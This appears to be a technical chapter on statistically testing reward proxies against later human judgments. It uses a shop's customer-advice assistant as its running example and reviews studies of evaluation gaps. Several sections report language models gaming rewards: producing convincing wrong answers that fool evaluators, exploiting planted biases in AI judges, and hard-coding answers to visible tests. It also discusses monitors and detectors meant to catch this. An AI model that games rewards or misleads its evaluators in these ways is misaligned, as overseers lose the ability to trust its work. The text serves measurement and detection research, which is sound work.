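| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions, evaluations of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

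Correctness barely rose in any of the three cases. A developer who compared the reward with these evaluators' verdicts would have seen both rise and might have concluded that the reward was sound. The verdicts were held out from training, and the evaluators were blind to the source and had a financial incentive to be accurate. These precautions did not expose the problem because the evaluators had the same weaknesses as the reward. On the programming task, the evaluators' verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with passing the two simplest tests, compared with 0.63 between evaluators and only 0.49 with actual correctness.

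The evaluators missed errors even though they spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The trained model's faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. Its wrong answers to questions had more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the models' errors misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed rewards caused most of the problem.

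Better judgments would have revealed the error with a small sample. Suppose a calibration function had predicted that the share of correct programs would rise by 14.3 percentage points, as approval did, but the share had not changed. Checking about 96 programs with the full set of tests would have been enough to detect the difference with 80% power.

The study used only small models and tight time limits. With 250 questions per model, the difference between two percentages near 50% has a standard error of about 4.5 points if the samples are independent. Using the same questions for both models probably reduces this error, but correctness could still have improved by a few points. The rise in approved errors is better evidence because it was large in all three cases.

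Later work has found related problems in larger systems. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reviews studies in which models went along with illogical medical requests or supported whichever side of a moral conflict they heard. It also describes how OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become so flattering that it was unreliable. The hindsight experiments by Liang and colleagues suggest that a partial remedy is to use judges who have information the proxy lacks, since they lower k, while judges with only the proxy's information may not.

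### What a failure to reject is worth

Even without these blind spots, a pass can be very weak evidence that the reward is sound. With 50 judgments and σ at 0.25, the test detects a shift of 0.05 only 29% of the time. Suppose the shop initially thinks the mean residual is equally likely to be zero or −0.05. A sound reward passes 95% of the time and a misspecified one 71%, so a pass lowers the probability of misspecification only from 50% to 0.71/(0.71 + 0.95), or 43%. With 196 judgments, a pass would lower it to 17%.

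*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about claims that a compressed model is as good as the original. If the evaluation is small enough, it won't detect any difference, so a developer could "pass" by collecting less data. An *equivalence test* removes this incentive by reversing the null hypothesis. The shop chooses a margin m, the largest mean residual it would consider negligible, and tests the null hypothesis that the true value is at least that large in either direction:

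|E_π[Y − f(R)]| ≥ m.

The usual method is to run two one-sided tests, one to rule out values of −m or lower and the other to rule out values of m or higher. If both reject at the 5% level, the shop can conclude that the mean residual is within the margin. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −m and m. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test leaves 5% at one end.

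Suppose the shop sets m at 0.05 before seeing the data, and σ is still 0.25. With 200 judgments and a mean residual of −0.01, the standard error is 0.018 and the 90% interval runs from −0.039 to 0.019, so the shop can conclude that the mean residual is within the margin. If the mean residual were −0.03, the interval would run from −0.059 to −0.001. The shop could not reject zero with the ordinary test at the 5% level, but it could not establish equivalence either, so it would need more data. With 50 judgments, the interval extends 0.058 on each side of the mean, so the shop could not establish equivalence even if the mean residual were exactly zero.

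To have an 80% chance of establishing equivalence when the true mean residual is zero, the shop needs

n = (2.93·σ/m)²,

which is 215 judgments here. If the true value is −0.02, it needs about 430, because only 0.03 separates that value from the margin. Star ratings are more demanding. With a standard deviation of 1.2 stars, a margin of 0.15 stars takes about 550 ratings and a margin of 0.05 stars takes about 4,900.

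The conclusion of an equivalence test depends heavily on the margin. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compares people's ratings of two systems on a five-point scale, with a margin of 0.25 points. The 90% interval for the difference runs from 0.002 to 0.229, so the systems count as equivalent even though the interval excludes zero. They would not count as equivalent with a margin of 0.20. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses a margin of 3 points on a 100-point scale, about 0.2 standard deviations, and also reports results for margins of 5 and 7.

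*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) sets the margin as a fraction of the natural variation among human annotators. That variation can be measured, but this makes the test easier to pass when the annotators are inconsistent. The shop would do better to base the margin on how large a shortfall would make it keep the old assistant, and it should choose the margin before seeing the interval. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* reports the smallest margin that each of its results would satisfy, but claims only that the data rule out larger effects. It calls one result, with a margin of 0.427 standard deviations, inconclusive.

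An equivalence test on the overall mean misses the same errors as the ordinary test. The shop can run one for each product group to check for errors that cancel, but no margin will reveal an error that its customers share. Small errors can also add up over time, a limitation that *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* notes for its own results. If the shop refits its calibration function after every release, ten assistants in a row could each add 0.04 to the error, pass with a margin of 0.05, and together move the scores by 0.40. The shop can catch this by keeping its original calibration function and testing each new assistant against that one too.

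## Gaps that appear when the reward is sound

The shop could use best-of-n sampling, in which its assistant writes several replies to each request and sends the customer the one a reward model scores highest. This produces a gap between scores and later judgments even when the reward model has no systematic error, so a test with an expected gap of zero will reject a sound reward.

### The best of 16 replies

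Suppose that a reply's score is its quality plus noise,

R = q + e,

where zero stands for an average reply. Quality q has a variance of 1. The noise e has a variance of 0.5, averages zero and is unrelated to quality. Both follow normal distributions.

The scores have a variance of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1.22. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning reply scores about 2.16. Quality accounts for 1/1.5, or two thirds, of the variance in scores, so a reply with score r has an expected quality of 2r/3. The winner is on average about 1.44 better than an average reply, and the other 0.72 of its score is noise. The noise averages zero over all the replies, but a reply with positive noise is more likely to win.

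Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives the general formula:

expected gap = √(V(1 − λ))·m_N.

V is the variance of the error, λ is the share of the score's variance that comes from quality, and m_N is the average maximum of N standard normal draws. Here the formula gives √(0.5 × 1/3) × 1.77 = 0.72.

| Replies per request | Winner's average score | Winner's average quality | Gap |
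| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.26 | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| 16 | 2.16 | 1.44 | 0.72 |
| 64 | 2.87 | 1.91 | 0.96 |

Customers get better replies as the number rises, but the gap also grows. If the later ratings are on the same scale and have their own noise with a standard deviation of 1, 21 rated winners are enough for a test against a zero gap to reject this reward 80% of the time.

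### The same gap in practice

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the effect in language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a model wrote four new versions of its instructions. The researchers scored each version on a small set of questions and kept the best one if it beat the current version. They also scored the final instructions on 600 questions not used in the selection. The grading rule was the same for both sets, so a faulty reward can't explain a difference in scores.

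In a preregistered study with four settings and eight runs in each, the final score on 16 selection questions was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than accuracy on the 600 questions. With 256 selection questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Hu and Tang found the same problem in GEPA, a published tool for improving prompts. With 16 validation questions, GEPA reported an improvement of 18.8 points on a banking-query task, but the real improvement was 1.2 points.

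Keeping only the changes that seem to help makes the problem worse. Suppose a change makes the true result worse by one standard error. The loop accepts it only when luck raises its score by more than that, and in those cases luck raises it by 1.53 standard errors on average. The accepted change therefore looks about half a standard error better than what it replaced.

Hu and Tang's most useful remedy was to score the starting and final instructions on 64 fresh questions. This removed the average bias and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. It works because new questions bring new noise. A reward model usually gives the same reply the same score every time, so rescoring the winners would not help the shop.

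### Testing against the expected gap

The shop can instead use its calibration function to work out how large a gap to expect. In the example, the function is f(r) = 2r/3. Choosing replies by their scores changes how often each score occurs, but it doesn't change the average quality of replies with a given score. The function is therefore still right for the winners. The null hypothesis is

E_sel[R − Y] = E_sel[R − f(R)],

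where E_sel is the average over the selected replies and Y is the later rating. The right-hand side is 0.72 here. This is the same condition as a zero mean residual, which is one more reason to test residuals instead of raw differences.

Suppose the shop collects later ratings for 100 winners and finds a gap of 1.00. A sound reward would produce a gap of 0.72, so the shop only has to explain the remaining 0.28. The residuals have a standard deviation of about 1.15, which gives a standard error of about 0.115. The excess is therefore about 2.4 standard errors, and the shop would reject the reward.

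The calibration data have to cover the scores that winning replies get. Only about 4% of ordinary replies score above 2.16, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 39. The shop can collect extra ratings for high-scoring replies, because choosing replies by score doesn't distort the calibration function. But if staff also choose by something else, such as picking the friendliest of the top replies, the function could be wrong for the replies that customers see.

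### Is this misspecification?

There is a case for saying yes, because the gap has a predictable direction, grows with the number of replies, and doesn't go away with more ratings. A shop that reported the winners' average quality as 2.16 would mislead people.

I would still distinguish the two, because the fault lies in how the shop reads the score, not in the reward.

In this example, no rule based on the score alone would do better than picking the highest-scoring reply, and multiplying that reply's score by two thirds corrects the estimate. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) calls the effect regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. If this is the only effect, true quality always rises with the proxy.

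With a faulty reward, increasing the number of candidates, n, can eventually make the chosen outputs worse. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) calculates that when a proxy overrates rare, poor outputs, true reward rises from 0.31 to about 0.68 and then falls towards 0.10 as n grows. The shop could look for such a fall by collecting later ratings at several values of n.

The line is less clean when noise differs between replies. Suppose scores for new products have a noise variance of 2 and scores for familiar products have 0.5. A score of 3 then implies an expected quality of 1.0 for a new product and 2.0 for a familiar one. Every score is unbiased, but choosing the highest favours replies with noisy scores, so the shop would do better to calibrate the two groups separately.

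A selection gap can also occur without noise. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives an example where a straight-line model fits past data almost exactly but recommends the most extreme treatment, whose real outcome is zero. Splitting the sample doesn't help, because the error lies outside the range of the data. The shop should attribute a gap to selection only if its calibration data include the scores in question.

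### When the noise has heavy tails

Very large errors are extremely rare under a normal distribution but much more common under a *heavy-tailed* one, where the probability of an error above x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x.

Suppose scores equal quality exactly, except that one reply in 1,000 has an error of between 20 and 2,000 points, equally likely to be upward or downward, so the errors average zero. If the highest-scoring of 16 replies to each request is selected, an upward error is present less than 1% of the time, and the selected reply's quality averages 1.75. With 4,000 replies, an upward error is present 86% of the time and determines which reply is selected, so average quality falls to about 0.5.

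Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied outputs whose score exceeds a threshold, assuming that error and quality are independent. They proved that if the error is sufficiently heavy-tailed compared with quality, raising the threshold eventually brings average quality back to that of an unselected output. If the error's tail is light enough and quality has no upper limit, average quality grows without limit as the threshold rises. They also showed that penalising a policy for moving away from the original model doesn't solve the heavy-tailed case, because some policies stay very close to that model and earn an enormous reward with no gain in quality.

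The researchers examined two reward models, the larger with 7 billion parameters, and found score distributions that mostly looked light-tailed. This is mildly reassuring about models of that period, though light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed too. The researchers also thought that real errors probably depend on quality.

Heavy tails also affect the test. In the example with 4,000 replies, the correct calibration function rises with the score and then drops to zero for scores above about 20. Isotonic regression would hide that drop, as it did with the five-star purchases earlier. A bounded reward prevents the extreme case, and star ratings are already bounded.

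### Forecasting the gain before optimising

In *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, Choi, Nam and Lee (2026) propose PACE (Proxy Alignment and Curvature Expansion), a method for forecasting the expected gap before a developer optimises anything. It needs a sample of outputs, each with a proxy score and at least two human ratings.

PACE models optimisation with the exponential weighting from the earlier RLHF formula, exp(t·r), where t stands for 1/λ. The strength of the optimisation, d, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new weights and the old ones, which is zero when they are the same. For small d, the average human rating rises by about

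A√d + B·d.

Let Z be the proxy score in standard deviations from its mean, and J the human rating minus its mean. Then

A = √2·E[J·Z] and B = E[J·Z²] − (2/3)·E[J·Z]·E[Z³].

A measures how strongly human ratings rise with the proxy. B measures how the benefit changes as optimisation gets stronger, and a negative B means the gains are starting to level off. The last term in B corrects for skewed proxy scores.

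In the example with normal noise, A is 1.15 and B is zero. At d = 0.10, quality should rise by 0.37 and the average score by 0.55, so the expected gap is 0.18. If B were −1, quality would rise by only 0.27 and the expected gap would be 0.28.

The researchers estimated A and B from 30% of the items in each dataset and forecast the gain on the rest, repeating this with 50 random splits. The table gives results at d = 0.10, in each dataset's own units.

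| Outputs and proxy | Average gain | Average error, A only | Average error, A and B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summaries, one human rater | 0.215 | 0.031 | 0.017 |
| Summaries, GPT-4o as judge | 0.068 | 0.017 | 0.012 |
| Translations, one human rater | 0.852 | 0.130 | 0.085 |
| Stories, one human rater | 0.333 | 0.016 | 0.015 |

The forecasts are good, with errors between 4% and 17% of the gain. Isotonic regression did about as well with the same data, so a team that already has a calibration function may not need PACE. The tests also only reweighted existing outputs and didn't train a model.

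PACE's forecast applies only to small amounts of optimisation. The researchers checked it mainly up to d = 0.10. Best-of-n sampling has a d of about ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.19 for the best of two replies and 1.84 for the best of 16, so PACE can't forecast the gap in this section's first example.

The researchers also trained a small model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, using a second reward model in place of human ratings. The gain was 0.021, about half of what ideal reweighting would have achieved at the same d. The forecast's average error was 0.017, only slightly smaller than the 0.021 error from predicting no gain. If a developer used such a forecast as the null hypothesis, inefficient training could look like a fault in the reward.

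### When maintainers reject code they once accepted

Noise in the later judgment can also produce a gap. METR, which evaluates AI models, measured this noise directly in a study published in March 2026. The study used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from open-source Python projects, in which an automated grader runs tests on each proposed code change, or patch.

METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project's code, from three of these projects. They reviewed 296 patches that five AI models wrote for 95 problems, and said whether they would accept each patch or request changes. The main analysis used their reviews of patches that had passed the grader and counted patches that had failed as rejected. On average, the share of patches that passed the grader was 34.9 percentage points higher than the share maintainers would accept.

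The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. METR didn't tell them which patches came from people, though they may have recognised some. They accepted only 68% of the 47. A developer who used the original acceptance as the proxy would therefore find a gap of 32 points, even though the projects had found all of this code good enough the first time.

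METR therefore divides each acceptance rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% becomes 50%. The grader's rates stay the same because it passes all the human patches. The average gap falls to 24.2 points (standard error 2.7). Together, the two gaps imply that the grader passed about 58% of AI patches and maintainers accepted about 23%, or 33% after adjustment.

The 68% baseline is an estimate from 47 patches. Its standard error is √(0.68 × 0.32/47), or about 7 points, which METR says its confidence intervals leave out. An error of 7 points in the baseline moves the adjusted gap by about 3.3 points. Combining this with the published standard error of 2.7 points gives about 4.3, and a 95% interval from roughly 16 to 33 points. The gap is still clearly above zero, but the estimate is much less precise than METR reported. This interval still doesn't account for having only four reviewers. The adjusted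 gap was 18.3 points for the project scikit-learn and 43.1 for pytest, which had a single reviewer.

Dividing by 0.68 also assumes that maintainers never accept a patch they should reject. If they accepted 10% of the bad patches that passed the grader, the adjusted gap would be about 28 points.

The remaining gap has several possible explanations. Maintainers rejected some patches for failing to fix the problem or breaking other code, and others for poor style. Poor style counts as a failure only if the target is code that a project would accept, rather than code that works. The models also had one attempt each, while human developers usually revise after feedback. METR doesn't treat the result as a fundamental limit on what the models can do.

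METR's result about progress over time is much weaker. Maintainers' adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the grader's pass rate, with a standard error of 5.5, which isn't significant at the 5% level. Among models that were the best available when released, the difference was 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. *Are LLMs not getting better*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found that a flat line predicted the maintainers' acceptance rates better than a rising one. Its conclusion that models had not improved at programming for over a year goes too far, because it rests on five models, too few to settle the question, and the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

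### When the proxy is too low

The grader can also reject good code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model didn't solve consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% had serious faults in their tests or descriptions. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. One set of tests imported a function by a name that wasn't in the problem description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description.

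OpenAI chose problems that o3 found hard, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It represents about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the 500. METR's maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the grader on 27 problems and found a valid patch for only one of those problems. That sample was small and not random, and the result is compatible with a true rate as high as 19%.

A grader that rejects some good work and passes some bad work can still have a pass rate close to the true one, because the two kinds of error partly cancel. Suppose 50 of 100 patches are good, and the grader rejects 10 of the good ones and passes 18 of the bad ones. It passes 58 in total, only 8 points above the true rate, although it is wrong about 28 patches. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports both kinds of error in SWE-Bench Pro. Some tests were too strict, and others checked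 so little that they could let incomplete fixes pass. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its earlier recommendation of the benchmark.

A team that reviews only the outputs its proxy approved will miss the good ones the proxy rejected. The team should therefore include some low-scoring outputs in its calibration sample.

### Repeated looks and many policies

Even with the right expected gap, the shop will raise too many false alarms if it reruns the test every week as after-use ratings arrive and stops at the first rejection. If it plans to collect 400 ratings but tests after every 40, the chance of rejecting a sound reward at some point rises from 5% to about 19%. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, point out that someone who checks the p-value indefinitely is certain to reject eventually.

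Testing many policies makes a false alarm more likely, as testing several questionnaire items did. With 20 sound versions of the assistant and independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The version with the largest measured shortfall will look worse than it is by an average of 1.87 standard errors, for the same reason that the best of 16 replies looks better than it is.

The Bonferroni correction handles both problems. For 20 versions, the threshold for each test would be 0.0025, which raises the number of judgments needed in the earlier example from 196 to 373 per version. For ten looks at one version, the threshold would be 0.005. That threshold is stricter than necessary because successive looks share most of their data. The shop also has to fix the number of looks in advance.

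An *e-process* lets the shop look as often as it likes. It works like the winnings from a series of bets against the null hypothesis. Suppose the calibration function predicts that at least 80% of customers will say the advice was good, and the shop is worried that the true share is 60%. It starts with a value of 1 and updates it after each answer:

- After a yes, it multiplies the value by 0.60/0.80 = 0.75.
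- After a no, it multiplies the value by 0.40/0.20 = 2.

If exactly 80% of customers say yes, the average multiplier is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 2 = 1, so the bets are fair. By Ville's inequality, the value then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however long the shop continues. The shop rejects if the value reaches 20. If the first nine answers are no, no, yes, no, no, yes, no, yes and no, the value goes from 1 to 2, 4, 3, 6, 12, 9, 18, 13.5 and 27, and the shop can stop.

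Reaching 20 in nine answers is unusually fast. If the true share is 60%, it takes about 30 customers on average. If the true share is 70%, the value hardly grows, because the shop has bet on a much larger problem. Zhou and colleagues address this by updating the bet as answers arrive, setting it each time before they see the next answer. The shop should also set the 80% figure at the low end of what its calibration data support, because the guarantee doesn't allow for error in that number.

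Zhou and colleagues let the auditor use earlier results to choose which group to examine next. Their null hypothesis is that every sufficiently large group meets a minimum standard. In some simulations, an auditor who already knew which group was weak could reject this hypothesis after 15 to 25 observations, but an auditor who has to search for that group needs more.

For 20 versions, the shop can combine the methods and require each e-process to reach 20/0.05 = 400, which takes about twice as many customers. Some published procedures omit this step. *PACE* (2026), a method for accepting changes to AI agents (unrelated to the forecast of the same name), limits the false-acceptance rate for each change but not for a whole series. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) instead spreads one error budget over all the decisions. If the shop doesn't know how many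 versions it will test, it could give version k a false-alarm rate of 0.05/(k(k + 1)). The first three versions would get 0.025, 0.0083 and 0.0042, and the total would never exceed 0.05.

If the shop is choosing which version to release, it may want to reverse the null hypothesis, as in an equivalence test. Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees*, treat each candidate as unreliable until the data reject that claim. The shop can then limit either the chance of approving any unreliable candidate or the expected share of unreliable ones among those approved. The first limit suits releasing a single version to all customers, while the second is enough for a shortlist that the shop will test again.

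## How well the gap finds errors that are known to exist

The shop calculated a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, but these figures are correct only if its assumptions hold. It can't check either figure on its own assistant because nobody observes the target, so when the test rejects, the shop can't tell a real error from a false alarm. Measuring the two rates requires running the test on rewards already known to be faulty and on others known to be sound.

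The shop could plant a known fault in its reward by adding half a star for every reply that contains the word "perfect". It could then train a copy of its assistant on the altered reward and see whether the test rejects. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) applies this idea to cheating by AI models. It puts known opportunities to cheat into existing test environments, so software can determine with certainty whether a model took one.

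Planted faults make the test look better than it is. The developer chooses their type and size, so finding them is weak evidence that the test would find faults nobody thought of. The developer also keeps them out of the reference (k = 0 in the earlier notation), whereas customers may carry a natural error from the chat into their later ratings.

Researchers can't plant some kinds of faults. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that any model asked to support a claim can invent a reference, even if nobody set up an opportunity to do so. An investigator has to check the citations afterwards and will make some errors.

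### Comparing a policy with a trusted one

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) describes an early test of detecting problematic policies that did not use later human judgments. Policies of different sizes were trained on faulty rewards in simulations of traffic and an epidemic. The simulators could calculate the true reward, and one of the researchers used it to label each policy acceptable or problematic, leaving out ambiguous cases. The five tasks had 74 policies in total, 38 of them problematic.

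The detectors compared each policy's actions with those of a trusted policy that people had found acceptable, and treated a large difference as suspicious. They had no access to the true reward. The researchers measured success by the AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random problematic policy a higher suspicion score than a random acceptable one. Guessing would score 50% on average. The three detectors scored between 45% and 89%, and each fell below 60% on at least one task. These figures are very imprecise. In the epidemic task, which had six problematic policies and seven acceptable ones, guessing would score between about 17% and 83% in 95% of cases.

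The researchers also reported F-1 scores, which combine the share of flags that are right with the share of problematic policies found. All three detectors scored 0.824 on one traffic task. Flagging every policy would have earned the same score, because seven of the ten policies in that task were problematic. Five of the 15 published F-1 scores are no better than the score from flagging every policy.

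Even a good detector of this kind could wrongly flag a policy that differs from the trusted one because it is better. Measuring the gap between proxy and outcome avoids this problem.

### Planting a bias in an AI judge

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a training environment called CHERRL with a known fault in its reward. An AI judge scores each answer from 0 to 1 against a rubric, which is a list of criteria for that prompt. A second AI judge looks for one planted feature. The proxy reward is

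J_biased = J_clean + 0.5·b,

where J_clean is the first judge's score and b is 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 if it doesn't.

The researchers tried four features: particular words, a polite or reassuring tone, a fixed format, and praise of the answer itself. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, with each feature, separately on instruction-following prompts and medical prompts, for a total of eight runs.

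The gap at each training step is the average of J_biased − J_clean, which equals half the share of answers that earn the bonus. If 20% earn it, the gap is 0.10. Both terms include the same clean score, so any noise in judging quality cancels out. A developer using human judgments would have to allow for that noise.

Wang and colleagues dated the onset of reward hacking using the gap and the feature's prevalence among answers with proxy scores of at least 0.99. They smoothed both series over five steps and found the first step at which both reached set thresholds. They repeated this for 12 pairs of thresholds, with gaps of 0.08 to 0.12 and prevalences of 15% to 30%. They used the most common step as the reference onset and the earliest and latest steps as its range.

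The model exploited the bonus in six runs. The table also shows the onset estimated by the researchers' best detector and scores on a benchmark for the same kind of task.

| Prompts and planted feature | Reference onset (range), in steps | Detector's estimate | Benchmark score after training without and with the bonus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions, particular words | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 33.3, 27.3 |
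| Instructions, format | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 33.3, 27.3 |
| Instructions, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 33.3, 23.7 |
| Medical, tone | 68 (68–79) | 75 | 47.4, 43.2 |
| Medical, particular words | 91 (91–95) | 86 | 47.4, 44.4 |
| Medical, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 | 47.4, 36.1 |

The dating rule doesn't require the clean score to fall, so it shows when the model began to exploit the bonus, not when it got worse. All six models did worse on the benchmark than the model trained without a bonus. But the medical models trained with the tone and word bonuses still scored slightly higher on the medical benchmark than the original model, which scored 42.8. If that benchmark measures the target, these two runs don't meet the definition of reward hacking in *Correlated Proxies*, which requires the trained policy to be worse than the one it started from.

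In the other two runs, the model never learned to exploit the bonus, so the proxy and clean scores stayed close together even though the reward had a planted fault from the first step. The model generally exploited a feature sooner if that feature already tended to appear in good answers. In the shop, an early assistant might likewise pass because it hasn't yet learned that customers reward enthusiasm, and a later one trained on the same star ratings might fail.

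### How people checked CHERRL

Five of the researchers read 120 answers from four of the runs, drawn from before, around and after the onset. They rated the planted feature in each answer as absent, weak or dominant, without knowing the answer's period or reward. All five agreed on 85 answers. Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.897. However, the researchers knew which feature to look for, unlike someone auditing a real reward. Their agreement shows that people can recognise the feature, but not that the onset dates are right.

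Two of the researchers also scored answers from 24 training steps, using the clean judge's rubrics. The judge's scores differed from theirs by an average of 0.095 in absolute value. This barely matters for the gap in CHERRL, because the clean score cancels out, but it would matter to a developer who used such a judge as the reference for a real reward. The average doesn't show whether the errors all ran in one direction. If they did, they would create a gap of 0.095 by themselves, about as large as the thresholds for dating the onset.

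### Detecting the planted biases

Wang and colleagues then tested detectors that had access to the answers, proxy scores and rubrics, but not the clean scores. Their best detector was an AI agent that chose which training steps to inspect and ran its own analyses. It raised an alarm in all six runs, and its estimates of the onset were off by a total of 120 steps, 82 of them in the run with the format bonus. Versions of Claude Code, a general coding agent, also raised an alarm in all six runs but dated the onset less accurately. A simpler monitor, which read the model's reasoning at 16 evenly spaced steps, missed three runs. Giving it the proxy scores didn't reduce the number of runs it missed.

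Six detections out of six are compatible with a true detection rate as low as 54%. More importantly, a detector that always raised an alarm would also get six out of six. The researchers didn't test the detectors on the two runs without reward hacking, so the experiment gives no false-alarm rate.

The detectors were also unreliable at identifying the cause. A version of the agent built on a different model dated the problem in the medical tone run to within 15 steps of the reference, but attributed it to the length of the answers. A developer who acted on that diagnosis would have penalised long answers and left the bonus in place.

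### A panel of stronger judges

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) looked for faults that nobody had planted. They trained the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions. During training, another AI model, the verifier, decided which of a question's criteria each answer met. They used GPT-4o-mini as a weak verifier and GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which took no part in training, marked the answers against the same criteria.

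Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the verifier had newly credited since the previous check and calculated the share, weighted by importance, that all three panel members rejected.

| Verifier and subject | Share of new credits rejected by the panel |
| --- | --- |
| Weak, medical | 39% at first, rising to 65% |
| Weak, science | 63% at first, rising to 75% |
| Strong, medical | 15% to 21%, with no upward trend |
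| Strong, science | 19% to 28%, with no upward trend |

With the weak verifier, only part of the gain in the proxy carried over to the panel's score. The verifier's scores were highest at or near the end of training. The panel's score for the medical answers rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450. Its score for the science answers rose from 0.30 to 0.36, then fell to 0.35. With the strong verifier, the panel's score followed the training score closely in both subjects.

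HealthBench gave similar results for the medical models. Its criteria come from physicians, though here GPT-4.1 applied them. The score of the model trained with the weak verifier rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. Mahmoud and colleagues say that the model lost 25% of its gain, but the loss calculated from their scores is 19%. The model trained with the strong verifier finished at 0.316.

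The rising share of rejected credits is weaker evidence than the panel's falling scores. Suppose the verifier wrongly gives 40 new credits at every check, while the model meets 60 new criteria at an early check and 20 at a late one. The rejected share rises from 40% to 67%, even though the verifier makes no more mistakes. This effect can't explain the panel's lower scores.

### How far the panel agreed with experts

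Mahmoud and colleagues compared the panel with human experts on about 3,200 judgments in each subject. They used macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for "pass" and "fail" verdicts. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 out of 100. The weak verifier scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, and the strong verifier scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science.

By this measure, the strong verifier agreed with people about as well as the panel did, so when the panel rejects a fifth of that verifier's new credits, it is hard to tell which is wrong. The researchers call their rejection rates lower bounds because a credit counts as rejected only if all three panel members reject it. This requirement is a weaker safeguard if the members make the same mistakes, and each agreed with the majority of the other two on 95% to 97% of criteria. The experts had also marked answers from GPT-4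 models, which had not been trained to satisfy these verifiers.

The panel did expose a different fault when it judged without the rubrics. The same three models compared medical answers from the original model with answers from the model trained with the strong verifier. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 higher for completeness but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

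A plausible reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something. The answers nearly tripled in length during training. Comparing the verifier with the panel could not reveal this fault while both used the same rubrics. The shop would have the same problem if it gave its expert judges the checklist it used for training.

This evidence has limits too. In the comparison without rubrics, the judges had instructions to pay special attention to factual errors and to favour a short, accurate answer over a longer one with several mistakes. No people compared the answers, so we don't know whether patients or doctors would have agreed with the judges.

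### Hidden tests for code

Code allows a more direct check, because a developer can hide some tests from the model. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026; first released in 2025) is a benchmark that gives coding agents 154 hard programming problems. The researchers hid 30% of the tests, up to ten per problem, and let the agents see and edit the rest. Passing the visible tests is the proxy, and the hidden tests provide the reference.

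Three agents attempted every problem: OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI. The researchers also had AI judges read the submitted code and used software to detect edits to the test files. They manually reviewed the runs that any of these methods flagged.

On the 145 problems with clear specifications, nine runs passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Two had hard-coded answers to the tests. Three used heuristics that worked on many tests but didn't solve the problem in general. The other four were honest attempts, of which three were too slow and one missed an unusual case. Three more heuristic solutions passed both the visible and hidden tests. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the hidden tests therefore caught five of the eight confirmed shortcuts and also flagged four of the 262 honest solutions (1.5%).

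Those four flags were false alarms for Gabor and colleagues, who were looking for cheating, because there was none. But the flags were correct if the developer wants to know whether passing the visible tests means that the code works.

Claude Code also hard-coded answers in two runs that still failed the visible tests. Those runs received no proxy credit for passing, so there was no gap to detect.

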